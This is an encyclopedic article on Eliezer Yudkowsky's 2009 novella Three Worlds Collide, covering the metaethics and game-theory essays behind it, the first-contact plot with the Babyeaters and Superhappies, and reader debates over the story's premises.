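# Three Worlds Collide: Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2009 novella, its plot, its serialization and the arguments behind it

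## The essays that led up to the story, 2008 to January 2009

*Three Worlds Collide* is a science fiction novella in eight parts by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence. He published it on a blog between 30 January and 6 February 2009. A human starship meets two alien species. One believes that eating its own children is the highest good, and the other wants to abolish all suffering, including humanity's. The crew must decide what to do about both, and the story has two endings.

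In the introduction to *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), Yudkowsky wrote that he meant the story to illustrate "some points on naturalistic metaethics", along with other issues of rational conduct. Metaethics is the study of what moral words mean and what, if anything, makes moral claims true. A naturalistic metaethics tries to answer these questions by appealing only to the natural world, including human brains. Yudkowsky had argued for such a view in the summer of 2008, and many of the story's first readers had followed the argument as he published it.

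### Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

Yudkowsky published the essays on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006. Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts. Yudkowsky wrote nearly an essay a day, with about thirty posts in January 2009. The linked series of these essays are known as the sequences.

Yudkowsky posted the last part of the story on Overcoming Bias on 6 February 2009, about three weeks before LessWrong launched, though people often describe it as a serial on LessWrong, the community site that now hosts it. According to Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community*, a beta version of LessWrong went live on 26 February with none of the old posts, and only administrators could post until 5 March. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* puts the founding in February, while the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement,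 puts it in early March. Either date is defensible. Yudkowsky then used the old Overcoming Bias posts as seed material for the new site, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's own blog. The imported posts kept their original dates, so all eight parts now appear on LessWrong with dates from before the site existed.

One reader asked whether fiction suited Overcoming Bias and whether a new, more open sister site might be a better home. Yudkowsky replied that the new site, Less Wrong, wasn't ready yet (on 27 January he had estimated one to two more weeks of work), and that people were asking right then what sort of values aliens might have. By Part 3, the same reader was complaining of "10,000 words of cod fiction".

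The 2015 book of the sequences, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, omits the story but includes most of the arguments discussed below. On the blog, Part 1 came directly after the essay *Value is Fragile* (2009). In the book, *The Gift We Give to Tomorrow* follows that essay instead.

### What "right" refers to

Yudkowsky's *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008) explains why any argument against eating children might fail to persuade an alien that eats its own. The essay considers all the minds that a trillion bits or fewer could specify. A claim about every one of them has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, so for any argument, however convincing to us, some possible mind presumably rejects it.

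The counting argument only makes an exception look likely, but a second argument, from physics, describes one. Suppose a transistor in some mind puts out +3 volts at the moment the mind accepts an argument. An engineer could build a near copy with a trapdoor under the transistor and a little gray man who climbs out at that moment and sets the output to −3 volts. Nothing in physics forbids this copy, so an argument's persuasive force depends on how the mind that receives it is built.

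This also applies outside morals. Yudkowsky's other example is a barrel from which someone has drawn four red balls and one white. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary ball of each colour to the count, gives a 5/7 chance that the next ball is red. A mind that starts from a different assumption about the barrel can obey the same laws of probability and arrive at 2/7. Few people would conclude that there is no fact about the barrel, so the essay alone does not make ethics a matter of taste, although readers have cited it as if it did. The essay also does not establish which minds are common. Aliens that a ship might meet would have evolved, and Yudkowsky allowed elsewhere that a sizable fraction of evolved species might have something like compassion.

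*The Meaning of Right*, which Yudkowsky posted on 29 July 2008, explains what "right" could mean if moral truth cannot rest on the agreement of all minds. It starts with an example of planning. A train is bearing down on a child, and flipping a switch will stop it. If it is right to flip the switch, it is also right to pull the string that flips it, and to press the button that pulls the string. Rightness passes backward from an outcome to the acts that cause it. A simple machine could work backward in the same way, labeling every state that leads to the child's survival until it labels an action it can take. For that machine, "should" would mean only "leads to the child living". Yudkowsky held that for a human being, "should" stands for an enormous computation that nobody can write down. The computation includes questions about who survived, whether people are happy and whether they control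 their own lives, as well as the arguments that would change the person's mind if they heard them.

Yudkowsky treats "right" as a function of one argument, Right(act), with the standard already fixed. The alternative is a function of two arguments, Right(agent, act), which applies whatever standard the agent uses. He illustrates the difference with a pill that would make him want to kill people. On the two-argument reading, killing would become right for him once he swallowed the pill, whereas on his own reading it would stay wrong and something other than morality would control him. On this view, an alien species that runs a different computation is not getting ours wrong, any more than a person doing addition is making mistakes in multiplication. An interpreter who translates an alien word as "good" merely because it guides what the aliens do has mistranslated it.

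*Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps*, a parable published on 10 August 2008, describes a species that cares only about building heaps of the correct size. The Pebblesorters approve of heaps of 23 and 29. They build heaps of 91 for a few centuries before rejecting them, and they fight a nuclear war over 1,957, which ends when a philosopher sets a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19. Yudkowsky never states the rule, but the correct sizes are prime numbers (91 is 7 × 13, and 1,957 is 19 × 103). The cynics, called Heap Relativists, deny that any heap is really incorrect. They are mistaken, since 91 either is or isn't prime, and the species has become better at finding such facts. But they also warn that artificial minds might decide to build heaps of 8, and on this they are closer to the truth than the majority, who assume that any sufficiently clever mind would see that 8 is wrong. Such a mind would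 see that 8 is not prime but would have no reason to care.

Commenters called this relativism, and they had a point, since the theory works just as well with the Pebblesorters' standard in place of the human one. People also expect morality to settle conflicts between parties who want different things. If humans and Pebblesorters fought over a galaxy, each could agree that the other was acting rightly in the other's sense of the word, and they would still keep fighting. One reader concluded that whoever had the bigger guns would win. Most onlookers would say that the two sides disagree about what is right, so a theory on which they don't disagree seems to have changed the meaning of "right."

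Yudkowsky rejected the label. He called the Pebblesorters' standard "p-right" and pointed out that humans and Pebblesorters could agree on every fact, including that splitting a heap of 38 into two heaps of 19 is p-right but not right. Both claims are true no matter who makes them. He said he followed the human standard because it is right, not because it is human. He acknowledged in *The Meaning of Right* that this is circular. A person can examine a moral belief only with the help of their other moral beliefs, much as they can check their reasoning only by reasoning.

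The reply does answer the kind of relativism on which morality is whatever somebody thinks it is, because it implies that no vote, pill or alien custom can make killing right. It does not meet the demand for arbitration, and Yudkowsky acknowledged this. He told readers who had hoped for a morality that binds every mind that he could not give that back. He wrote that people faced with a psychopath who insists on having the whole pie may still reach a peaceful settlement through bargaining and game theory, but such a settlement leaves the two sides' values as far apart as before.

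### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The best-known game-theoretic model of such a standoff is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players separately choose whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Yudkowsky's *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (3 September 2008) presents the usual payoffs, the usual story about prisoners, and a replacement story. The table compares the three, with player 1's result listed first. In the last column, player 1 is humanity.

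| Player 1, player 2 | Standard payoffs | Years in prison | "True" version |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips |
| D, C | 5, 0 | 0, 3 | 3 billion lives, 0 paperclips |
| C, D | 0, 5 | 3, 0 | 0 lives, 3 paperclips |
| D, D | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 2 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Player 1 does better by defecting in either case, and so does player 2, so both defect and get 2 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

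In the usual story of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two arrested criminals each face a year in prison. Testifying takes a year off one's own sentence and adds two to the partner's. These payoffs create a real dilemma only if the prisoners care nothing for each other, and Yudkowsky objects that people cannot honestly imagine being that indifferent. Most people would be troubled to walk free while a partner served three years. Because they prefer joint silence to a successful betrayal, they are no longer imagining a Prisoner's Dilemma, and they look for ways to make sure that both sides cooperate.

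A commenter expressed this algebraically. Let each player's satisfaction be aX + bY, where X is their own payoff, Y is the other player's, and a + b = 1. If a equals b, the two players are always equally satisfied with an outcome, so satisfactions of 5 and 0 can never occur and the dilemma disappears. If a is twice b, raw payoffs of 10 and −5 are needed to produce satisfactions of 5 and 0.

To restore the dilemma's full force, Yudkowsky looked for a partner no human would sympathize with. Four billion people have a fatal disease. The only way to produce the cure, substance S, is to work with a paperclip maximizer from another dimension, an imaginary agent that wants more paperclips in its own universe and feels neither pleasure nor pain. The two sides have never met before and will never meet again. Each gets one chance to seize extra S for itself, but doing so destroys some of it. Betrayal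 seems like the decent choice, since giving up a billion lives for two paperclips is grotesque. The agent cares as little about the lives as humans do about the paperclips. If both sides betray each other, one billion people survive instead of the two billion that cooperation would have saved.

Hanson objected in the comments that the entries in a payoff matrix are supposed to cover everything a player cares about, including the other player's fate, and that nearly every textbook says so, though students keep misunderstanding it. Yudkowsky replied that this was his point, because telling people what the numbers mean does little until they have an example in which the numbers really do mean that. Hanson agreed that the new example was clearer on this, but would still start beginners with the prisoners. They disagreed only about how to teach the theory. Yudkowsky ends the essay by asking the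 reader what to do in the true dilemma, without giving an answer, and he remarked in the comments that he had never said he would defect.

### Fun Theory

Betraying a paperclip maximizer hurts nobody, but the aliens in the story can suffer, and one of the two species is devoted entirely to ending suffering. Yudkowsky had been examining that goal in Fun Theory, a series of essays from December 2008 and January 2009 on what would make a very good future worth living in.

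*Serious Stories*, of 8 January 2009, begins with a problem for novelists. According to writing manuals, stories need pain, and, as George Orwell had complained, nobody would want to live in any of the Utopias that writers have described. Yudkowsky suggests that the fault might lie with Utopia or with the human brain, which produces pain far more easily than pleasure. Nothing ordinary feels as good as torture feels bad. Perhaps the great stories are tragedies only because happiness isn't intense enough, in which case the brain needs repair. Yudkowsky quotes David Pearce, whose *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) predicts that technology will replace pain with "gradients of bliss" and that the last unpleasant experience in the world will have an exact date. He thought this was very probably feasible, as Pearce claimed. Some people already live without any physical pain, and although they have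 to check themselves for cuts and burns, he had never heard that mild pleasures torment them instead.

Yudkowsky is torn over whether to eliminate pain entirely. He offers an alternative, "the path of courage", which would remove the pain that grinds a mind down, keep the rest, and make people stronger, so that there would still be broken legs and broken hearts "but no broken people". He suggests this out of caution, because human nature is a balance of conflicting parts and he doesn't know how many large ones could be removed before it collapsed into something simpler, such as a pleasure maximizer. But he also wonders whether he is just afraid of the larger change. A child who had never known cancer or slavery would not count their absence as progress, and might want to get rid of heartbreak next, and then whatever pain was left. Yudkowsky asks whether there would be any point in delaying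 the last step, and says he doesn't know.

He was much surer that pleasure alone is not enough. *In Praise of Boredom*, of 18 January, names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's value. *Value is Fragile* describes what such losses might look like. A mind with every human value except boredom would find one excellent experience and replay it forever. A mind that wanted the feelings people enjoy, but did not require them to be about anything, would feel that it had made a discovery or found the perfect lover when it had done neither. A mind that valued everything except experience would make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. LessWrong's *Complexity of value* compares leaving out part of human value to dialling nine digits of a ten-digit phone number correctly, which does not connect the caller to someone 90 per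 cent like their friend.

Yudkowsky claimed only that more than one of these losses would be fatal, not that all of them would be. He left out most of the defence because, he said, it rested on three quarters of what he had written for the blog. Critics have replied that novelty and contact with reality are not human quirks, because almost any agent does better with fresh information and accurate beliefs. Yudkowsky partly anticipated this objection in the essay, arguing that an agent that looks for new options only as a means will explore for as long as exploring helps, then settle on the best thing it has found and repeat it. That seems a fair answer about boredom, but it is a weaker one about contact with reality, which any agent with goals outside its own head will keep needing.

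The bad futures in *Value is Fragile*, published on 29 January 2009, are extreme, the standard one being a universe of paperclips. They offer little guidance about a species that shares most human values but differs on one point that humans cannot accept. *In Praise of Boredom* briefly suggests that we might want aliens as friends if they had independently evolved those three qualities. *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)* followed on 30 January. Its opening sentence sets the story in a future "where AI never worked", which rules out a paperclip maximizer.

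## The first contact: Parts 1 to 4

In the future of *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, molecular nanotechnology never worked and biotechnology only partly did. People travel by starlines, wormholes that appear near stars and follow no spatial pattern. More than a billion of them lead away from the Sun. Most colonies are a single jump from Earth, but every world that humans have explored lies beyond the range of Earth's telescopes, so two civilizations can be neighbours on the network without either having seen any trace of the other.

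A nova brings the three species together. When a starline flares up, a human science ship, the *Impossible Possible World*, goes through it and finds the debris of an exploded star, along with an alien ship that has also come to look. A third species arrives soon afterwards.

Readers recognised the "Alderson" force that opens the starlines from the Alderson Drive in *The Mote in God's Eye*, a 1974 novel by Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle. One reader also noticed that the novel's aliens breed as prolifically as Yudkowsky's. The starlines are laid out differently from Alderson's "tramlines", however. A commenter who had once talked with Dan Alderson, the drive's namesake, recalled that tramlines join neighbouring stars. Roughly, a usable line connects two stars if no third star appears brighter at any point between them, so a species would meet its neighbours first.

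The humans aboard live for centuries, and a person earns the title Lord or Lady by practising one profession for a hundred years. Lord Akon, an Administrator, chairs the ship's conference and makes its decisions, though a vote of no confidence could remove him. The Lord Pilot and the Lady Sensory, who runs the ship's sensors, become his main opponents. The Ship's Confessor, who wears a silver hood, is responsible for keeping the group's decisions sane and has sworn never to lead. When the ship's psychologist becomes humanity's first Xenopsychologist, she loses her title because she hasn't practised the new profession for a hundred years.

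Akon has to make his first decision within minutes. The aliens could use a beam to extinguish the self-sustaining reaction that powers the ship's shields against the nova's radiation. The Pilot wants to put up a deflector. The aliens have raised none, so Akon leaves his down too, hoping that any species in space understands the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Pilot objects that the aliens lose nothing by going without a deflector, because their power source is ten times weaker and a deflector wouldn't save them.

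The aliens transmit petabytes of data, apparently a large part of their network, and an old program translates it with 70 per cent confidence. Their first message includes the lines "You have not kicked us" and "Therefore you eat babies". The crew laughs. Akon sends texts and images in return, leaving out the principles behind any technology less than about a century old. By the next day the crew has read enough to know that the aliens meant the second line literally.

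### How the Babyeaters came to eat their children

The aliens are tall crystalline creatures. "Babies" turns out to be a poor translation, because the children have full-sized brains in tiny bodies and can talk, and they protest while their parents eat them. A parent may spawn a hundred, of whom one survives. Since becoming a technological species, the Babyeaters could have altered themselves to bear one child at a time, and they chose not to. The Xenopsychologist reconstructs how this came about:

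1. Their ancestors spawned hundreds of young in a season, as many fish do. While still about as clever as chimpanzees, they began to farm edible crystal, formed tribes to guard it, and kept all the tribe's children in a common pen.
2. There was never enough crystal. Each parent still gained by adding more children to the pen, since more of that parent's own would survive.
3. The tribe as a whole raised more survivors if the adults ate most of the children early and fed the rest properly. A parent who secretly spared their own children would do better still, and cheating of this kind normally prevents a trait that benefits the group from evolving among non-relatives.
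4. Punishment removed the advantage of cheating. The tribe treated anyone who hid a child, or went easy on their own during the winnowing, as human tribes treat traitors.
5. The emotions that enforced this first rule were then available for other uses. As their societies grew more complex, the Babyeaters acquired honour, friendship and loyalty, all built on the feelings that had evolved for infanticide.

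Their word for "good" therefore means "to eat children", and the symbol for "wrong" is also the symbol for "mercy". They may have taken the humans for fellow babyeaters because the humans hadn't opened fire. One commenter thought sacrifice for the group was too familiar a value for a proper alien. Another replied that this confuses the value with its cause. Eating children once served the tribe, which explains why the Babyeaters care about it, but they now hold it as a terminal value, something wanted for its own sake.

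The Lady Sensory wonders whether anyone could convince the Babyeaters that they are wrong. The Confessor doubts it, and the Xenopsychologist adds that success might be worse than failure. The Babyeaters have no concept of forgiveness, so if they came to see their past as humans do, they would hunt themselves to extinction. The closest they come to tolerance is the idea of a reasonable mistake, which arrived with the scientific method. They no longer had to kill everyone who held a false theory, since someone might have reasoned correctly from too little data. After one last war, in which the scientists killed all the non-scientists, the Babyeaters reached world peace.

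### The argument over whether such a species could evolve

A commenter whom the others called Carl found this implausible. He asked why the Babyeaters hadn't kept a separate pen for each family. If parents could favour their own children, they could recognise them, and feeding one's own young is among the most common behaviours in nature. He argued that this would surely have evolved more easily than an elaborate system for enforcing impartial slaughter.

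He then argued that the common pen would collapse by itself. If a hundred adults share a pen and divide food equally among all the children, only about a hundredth of what a parent grows reaches that parent's own offspring, whereas every extra child they spawn is theirs. Selection therefore favours parents who spawn as much and farm as little as they can, until the tribe starves or a better-fed tribe exterminates it. The surviving tribes would be those that punish people for contributing too little food. But parents who have to put their effort into farming have little left for surplus children, so there would be hardly any children to winnow.

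Carl illustrated this with a hypothetical tribe that spends 90 per cent of its effort on reproduction and 10 per cent on food, producing 5,000 children and feeding 30 of them. In his example, a gene then appears that makes its carriers punish bad farmers and anyone who fails to punish them. Everyone ends up with more surviving children and the tribe wins its wars, so the gene spreads and babyeating declines.

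Yudkowsky replied that infants might take very few resources compared with feeding a child through its growth spurt. The Babyeaters winnow their children just before that spurt, so a tribe that bore fewer children would save little and might lose the benefit of weeding out the weak. The tribe would also cast out the first carriers of Carl's gene for condemning neighbours who had broken no existing rule. He added that evolution often fails to make improvements that look simple. Carl answered that one or two determined punishers can make a whole group comply by threatening it, and that the babyeating rule itself must have spread from a few individuals in the same way. He also asked why, if a full-sized brain takes so few resources, the adults hadn't shrunk, since five hundred tool-using dwarfs would beat one giant.

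Carl granted that he had shown the species to be improbable, not impossible. Yudkowsky admitted that he had needed baby-eating aliens for the story, "so I wrote the bottom line first", and then worked out an explanation for them. He knew of no fact in evolutionary biology that the Babyeaters contradicted, and he noted that a laboratory experiment in group selection had once produced cannibalism. But past a certain point, he told readers to invoke the "MST3K Mantra", the advice from the television comedy *Mystery Science Theater 3000* that it's just a show and viewers should relax.

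Carl had the stronger biological argument, but how much that matters depends on what the Babyeaters are meant to show. To illustrate Yudkowsky's metaethics, they need only be possible, because the claim is that a mind could reason well and still want to eat its own children. Carl was worried about their use as a warning to optimistic science fiction fans about what evolution tends to produce, and an improbable species is a poor example of that. He thought that many evolutionary paths were more likely and at least as abhorrent. Yudkowsky twice asked him to name one. Yudkowsky also defended the choice on literary grounds, arguing that readers would have known what to do about orcs, whereas a conflict between good and good makes them choose a side.

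### Akon refuses to fire

In Part 2, *War and/or Peace*, the crew quarrels over the Babyeaters' children. When the Master of Fandom, the ship's expert on stories, says that one can't impose human standards on aliens, the Lady Sensory slaps him. He then suggests that the children might want their parents to eat them. The Xenopsychologist says that they don't. They run away because they haven't yet developed the adult emotions, and they are a lot like human children. The Lady Sensory asks whether it would be right for the Babyeaters to eat human children just because they wanted to. The Pilot says no, and agrees that it makes no difference whose children they are.

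He proposes to destroy the alien ship while humanity still has the advantage of surprise, then come back with an army. Every year the Babyeaters kill ten times as many children as they have adults, so even a bloody war might save lives. The Master of Fandom asks what happens when the rescued children grow up and want to eat their own. Humans could alter the species to bear one child at a time, but the Xenopsychologist thinks the altered adults would see themselves as horrors and that killing them would be kinder. Then the Engineer reports that a child's crystal brain resists digestion, so an eaten child probably stays in great pain for about a month. The Pilot and the Lady Sensory say they will leave human society and fight alone if they have to.

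That detail also changed the argument in the comments. Carl had said he would rather have a Babyeater world than a universe of paperclips. Yudkowsky asked if he still thought so after Part 2, and said he himself would choose the paperclips, provided nothing in them could feel.

Akon refuses to fire. He says he has only now understood the Prisoner's Dilemma, because this time betrayal seems right even if the other side cooperates. The Babyeaters have learned that humans don't eat babies, and they still haven't attacked. The Pilot repeats that they know an attack would make no difference. But he had warned on the first day that the aliens could kill everyone aboard by snuffing out the shields. Akon replies that they could therefore have destroyed the ship, fled, and hoped that no other humans followed. They held back even though their whole species was at stake against one crew. They had something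 to gain by striking first, so their restraint is better evidence of good faith than the Pilot allows.

It does nothing for the children, who are not players in this game and suffer so that the adults can have peace. Akon has no answer to that, and the Pilot threatens to have him voted out. The Confessor stops them both. He calls the Pilot's crusade a violation of sanity, because the Pilot has declared war without saying what he would do after winning it. He says the crew should discuss the problem thoroughly before anyone proposes a solution, since a proposal now would split them into camps. If they understand the consequences and still choose to divide humanity or wipe out a species, he won't interfere.

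While the humans argue, the Babyeaters send a carefully composed, two-megabyte treatise urging them to eat their own children. The treatise argues that a species that bears hundreds of young and eats nearly all of them evolves faster and so survives longer, and that these principles of evolution and survival are universal. It also quotes human authorities on loyalty, sacrifice and population control. These include Adolf Hitler, because the Babyeaters assume that humans would only put a respected thinker in charge of a country.

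The Pilot asks whether the Babyeaters have ever tried bearing thousands of children, which should speed up evolution further. They easily could but haven't. The Lady Sensory points out that humans already select among millions of sperm, which is a stronger filter than eating children. She wonders if the Babyeaters might adopt something similar, but the Xenopsychologist replies that they were eating babies for millions of years before they had heard of evolution. The treatise has the same flaw that Yudkowsky acknowledged in his account of the Babyeaters' origins, which is that the conclusion came before the reasons. Akon admits that he had thought of writing them a similar message. The Confessor insists that somebody should at least read theirs, because they wrote it honestly and in good will.

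### The Superhappies

The third ship arrives at the end of Part 2. In Part 3 its crew hails the humans in English, having received a copy of the human archive from the Babyeaters, and asks whether they would like to have sex.

The question is friendlier than it sounds. Humans store inherited information in DNA and think with electrical and chemical signals between neurons. The new species appears to use one chemical system for both. Its members exchange thoughts as well as genes during sex, which was probably their only means of communication before they became intelligent. They use "love" to mean the emotions that developed around this exchange. When Akon confirms that human genes and thoughts use separate systems, their speaker weeps because they have travelled so far and found no trace of love.

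The Super Happies also feel the pain of others as their own. When their crew learns about the Babyeater children, it becomes too distressed to work and withdraws to the ship's Pleasuring Center. Three members known as *kiritsugu* take over, following a tradition that began with people who gave up happiness to become better at helping others. One of them, the Lady 3rd, negotiates with Akon. Her people do not say things they disbelieve, even as jokes or out of politeness, and they have learned not to withhold information. She is baffled that the humans cannot name their best current plan for the Babyeaters. The Confessor explains that once humans name a favourite, they find it hard to consider anything else.

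The Lady 3rd then addresses humanity, saying that humans prefer pleasure to pain, truth to lies and peace to violence. Her species, which calls itself the Maximum Fun-Fun Ultra Super Happy People, shares these preferences and has acted on them by abolishing bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic conflict. Humans, she says, had the technology to repair themselves but did not use it. Their suffering now hurts the Superhappies too, and she asks humanity to end it.

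Akon argues that if the Superhappies choose to share other people's pain, they too must think that some pain is worth having. The Lady 3rd answers that he has the inference backwards. Her people have a general ability to feel what others feel, and they saw no need to complicate it by excluding pain because they never expected to meet a star-travelling species that hadn't repaired itself. If they ever met one that they could not repair, they would edit the pain out of their sympathy and keep only an urge to help. When Akon says that humans have chosen to live as they do, she replies that their children haven't. She says that a child in pain doesn't think about what the pain means and only wants it to stop, and that when a child anywhere calls for that, her people will answer even if it takes 65,536 ships.

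Just before the third ship arrived, the humans had used the same argument against the Babyeaters. They had dismissed the adults' customs and sincere philosophy because the victims were children who did not share them. The Lady 3rd applies that premise to human children, and her side has a similar advantage in technology. Akon notices that she describes human children in almost the same words his crew used for the Babyeater young.

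A human could reply that most human children who suffer grow up, and many later decide that some of the pain was worth having, while ninety-nine in a hundred Babyeater children never get the chance. This is a good reason to treat the Babyeaters' case as far more urgent, but it doesn't fully answer the Lady 3rd, because the approval comes from an adult who has learned to approve of pain, not from the child who was suffering.

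### The Confessor's advice

In *Interlude with the Confessor (4/8)*, Akon asks the Confessor whether humanity went wrong when it kept its pain. The Confessor says that neither alien species is evidence of this, because the Babyeaters do what is babyeating, the Superhappies do what is super happy, and "They are not asking the same question we are". Akon studied metaethics at sixteen and knows all this, but it doesn't help him when he thinks of a ten-year-old screaming over a broken finger that human doctors only partly numb. The Confessor says that human brains produce an error signal whenever something human-shaped disagrees with them. He asks whether Akon would like a life without pain or sorrow, having sex all day long. Akon says not really, and the Confessor tells him that he has judged and that there is nothing else to it.

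Readers objected to the question. One called it a false dilemma, another would have preferred a healthy life without pain and with as much sex as he wanted, and a third pointed out that the Superhappies also explore the universe and learn. The Confessor's first point can still hold, because humans can learn nothing about their own standard from an alien verdict about a different one. But the Lady 3rd had also argued from things that humans themselves care about. On Yudkowsky's theory, the arguments that would change a person's mind are part of what "right" means for that person, so Akon's quick answer doesn't refute her argument.

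The Confessor then lowers his hood. He is more than five hundred years old, one of the few people born on Earth before star travel and the drugs that stopped ageing, and he was once a violent thief and drug dealer. He is glad they met the Babyeaters, because the Babyeaters' children would otherwise still have been dying with nobody to rescue them. He also thinks the Superhappies will save the children even if humans don't, and that this might outweigh humanity's own extermination. Akon is sure humans would have acted by themselves. The Confessor, who saw in his youth what people tolerated, expects they would have been shocked for a while and then got used to it.

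The Confessor still refuses to take charge, and uses a piece of history to explain why the old must not lead. Non-consensual sex was once illegal, he says, and people his age nearly attempted a coup when the younger generation legalized it. Akon finds the old law quaint and tries not to smile. He asks how much the Confessor lost betting on disaster in the prediction markets, which implies that no disaster came.

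In the comments, Yudkowsky called this a "Weirdtopia premise". The term comes from *Building Weirdtopia*, one of his Fun Theory essays, and means a future that would shock people today but might be better than the Utopia they would design. He imagined a society that had moved the boundaries of consent without abolishing them, where "no" would still mean no in some other part of life. Kissing someone against their will might be a serious violation there, but he compared it to having a naked photograph posted online today, without the threat of injury and death that rape carries. The story includes none of this explanation. He also admitted to a hidden motive involving a different story, and readers thought he was testing their reaction. In a note at the end of Part 4, he says that such conduct in real life is rape and that he supports the law against it.

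Several readers defended the passage as a demonstration of how far values can drift. Others thought Yudkowsky had picked a bad example and then failed to explain it. One woman wrote that he should have thought about rape as a means of torturing and dominating women before tossing it into a line about how well adjusted the future is, and complained that she had to scroll through the comments to find his explanation. Another commenter predicted that many women, unlike the typical male reader, would be too uncomfortable to treat the premise as a hypothetical. Others doubted that the custom could work, and asked what would happen if a dozen people wanted the same partner at once.

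MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] Interlude with the Confessor*, reopened the chapter for discussion and received one comment, in which a reader asked Yudkowsky whether his views on consent had changed and whether he would now leave the subject out.

The passage also weakens the humans' position against the Superhappies. Another reader argued that a society that lets one person impose their idea of fun on another has already given up the principle it would need to refuse the Lady 3rd. Yudkowsky's explanation weakens this objection, since his future humans still recognise some refusals, but readers cannot learn that from the story alone.

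## The bargain, the readers' challenge and the two endings: Parts 5 to 8

In Part 5 the crew looks for a plan of its own before asking the Superhappies for theirs. The ship normally uses prediction markets to guide its decisions, but prices are swinging too wildly to be useful, so the Master of Fandom summarises the crew's best suggestions. Humans and Superhappies would invade the Babyeaters together, alter the children's brains so that they never want to eat their own young, sterilise the adults and imprison any who resisted. If the prisons cost too much, the invaders would kill most of the prisoners and keep enough alive to pass on the culture. Humanity would supply labour and capital, and the Superhappies would supply the technology.

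The crew has already found two faults in this. The Superhappies could treat humans in the same way, and they don't need human labour or capital. The Lord Programmer found that the delay before each of their replies grew roughly in proportion to its length, and from that rate he estimates that they think 15 to 30 times as fast as humans. From their ship's technology, he puts them two centuries of human-speed thinking ahead of humanity, or about 1,200 years of it past their own Scientific Revolution. At their speed, that would take 40 to 80 calendar years. The Xenopsychologist suspects that it took only about 30, because Superhappies can probably pass on skills during sex, and each of them may remember everything their Newtons and Einsteins knew.

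Their ship is also growing. The Lady Sensory reports that it is absorbing dust and energy from the nova and getting 2 per cent wider every hour. At that rate it doubles in about 35 hours (ln 2 / ln 1.02) and can then split in two. After a week, one ship would have become the equivalent of about 28. Reaching the 65,536 ships that the Lady 3rd had spoken of would take sixteen doublings, or a little over 23 days, if every new ship could absorb as much as the first.

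### The Superhappies' terms

Akon asks the Lady 3rd what her people are planning. She proposes that the three species change their values until each can accept the others, with compensation for every change. She calls this a starting point for negotiation.

| Species | What it must change | What it gets in return |
|---|---|---|
| Babyeaters | Eat children only before they become self-aware; give up bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles | Both other species start eating their own infants |
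| Humans | Give up bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles; bear extra infants and eat most of them before they become self-aware | The Superhappies learn to make art that humans like, acquire a sense of humour and come to want more complex pleasures; humans also receive "untranslatable 2", the Superhappies' counterpart to love |
| Superhappies | Bear and eat extra infants; take on the new tastes that they offer to humans | An end to the suffering that they feel through the other two; sex with humans, by mechanical aids |

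The Babyeaters could keep their hunt. Their children would still run and scream, and could even voice simple objections, but would not become self-aware until after the age at which the adults eat them. The Superhappies set limits on their own changes. They still won't lie, and their total pleasure must not fall much.

The Lady 3rd expects the Babyeaters to refuse. If they do, her people will change them by force and still adopt some of their values in exchange. When a reader asked why her people would bother to do this after the negotiations had failed, Yudkowsky replied that they were being nice, which was more or less the whole premise of the species.

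The Lord Pilot says no, but the Xenopsychologist doesn't think the Superhappies were giving humanity the option to refuse. Akon points out that the Superhappies have offered humanity more than humanity was going to offer the Babyeaters, since nobody aboard had thought about compensating them. The Lord Programmer adds that human ships can't outrun the Superhappies, and that nobody can close a starline or hide one that is open. Akon never makes a counter-offer, and readers have argued since about whether the terms were fair.

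### The falsified constant

The Ship's Engineer has found a way to close a starline. He compared the physical constants in the Babyeaters' archive with the human values, and almost all of them matched except Alderson's coupling constant, a measure of how strongly the force behind the starlines acts on the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. The Babyeaters' figure was ten billion times the human one. According to human textbooks, the interaction is so weak that physicists had to build a generator the size of a small moon to measure it, so nobody could easily check their result. But if the Babyeaters were right, an ordinary ship's drive would be enough to test it. The Engineer ran the test and confirmed the Babyeaters' figure.

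Human physicists had published a false number to hide a weapon. Any ship with a medium-sized Alderson drive can make a star go supernova. Part 7 explains that Alderson force helps nuclei in the star to fuse, and that fusion produces more Alderson force. The ship feeds a fraction of this output back into the reaction until each cycle produces more than the last. The Engineer reads out a multiplication factor of 1.05, at which the reaction doubles in about 14 cycles, and shortly afterwards 1.2, at which it doubles in about four.

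One reader thought that if scientists had covered up one dangerous discovery, they might have covered up others, so the crew should search the archive for promising artificial intelligence projects that had been mysteriously discontinued.

A starline disappears when the star at either end is destroyed. The recent nova left the starlines intact because it only burned hydrogen on the surface of a white dwarf, which had drawn the gas from a companion star. The Pilot proposes to blow up the companion. The human route runs from Earth through Huygens, a colony system, to the nova, where it meets the starlines of the two alien species. Without the nova system, the three networks would have no known connection. The plan would also kill the crew, which the Pilot considers a minor detail.

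The aliens would be unlikely to find another way in. Opening a new starline is expensive, and a species that opens one at random has little chance of reaching an inhabited system. The three species met only because the nova made every starline connected to that star flare up at once, which attracted any civilisation with a world next to it. Some readers still expected the Superhappies, who multiply fast, to find another route. Yudkowsky answered that they could expand very quickly in principle but did not seem to be doing so, and that humans could also choose to grow much faster.

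Akon points out that if the crew destroys this system, nobody can reach the Babyeaters either, and they will go on eating their children indefinitely. He says the Superhappies would make humanity into something less than human, "but not all that much less", and that people would still have art, stories and love. He asks whether staying fully human is worth the children's lives.

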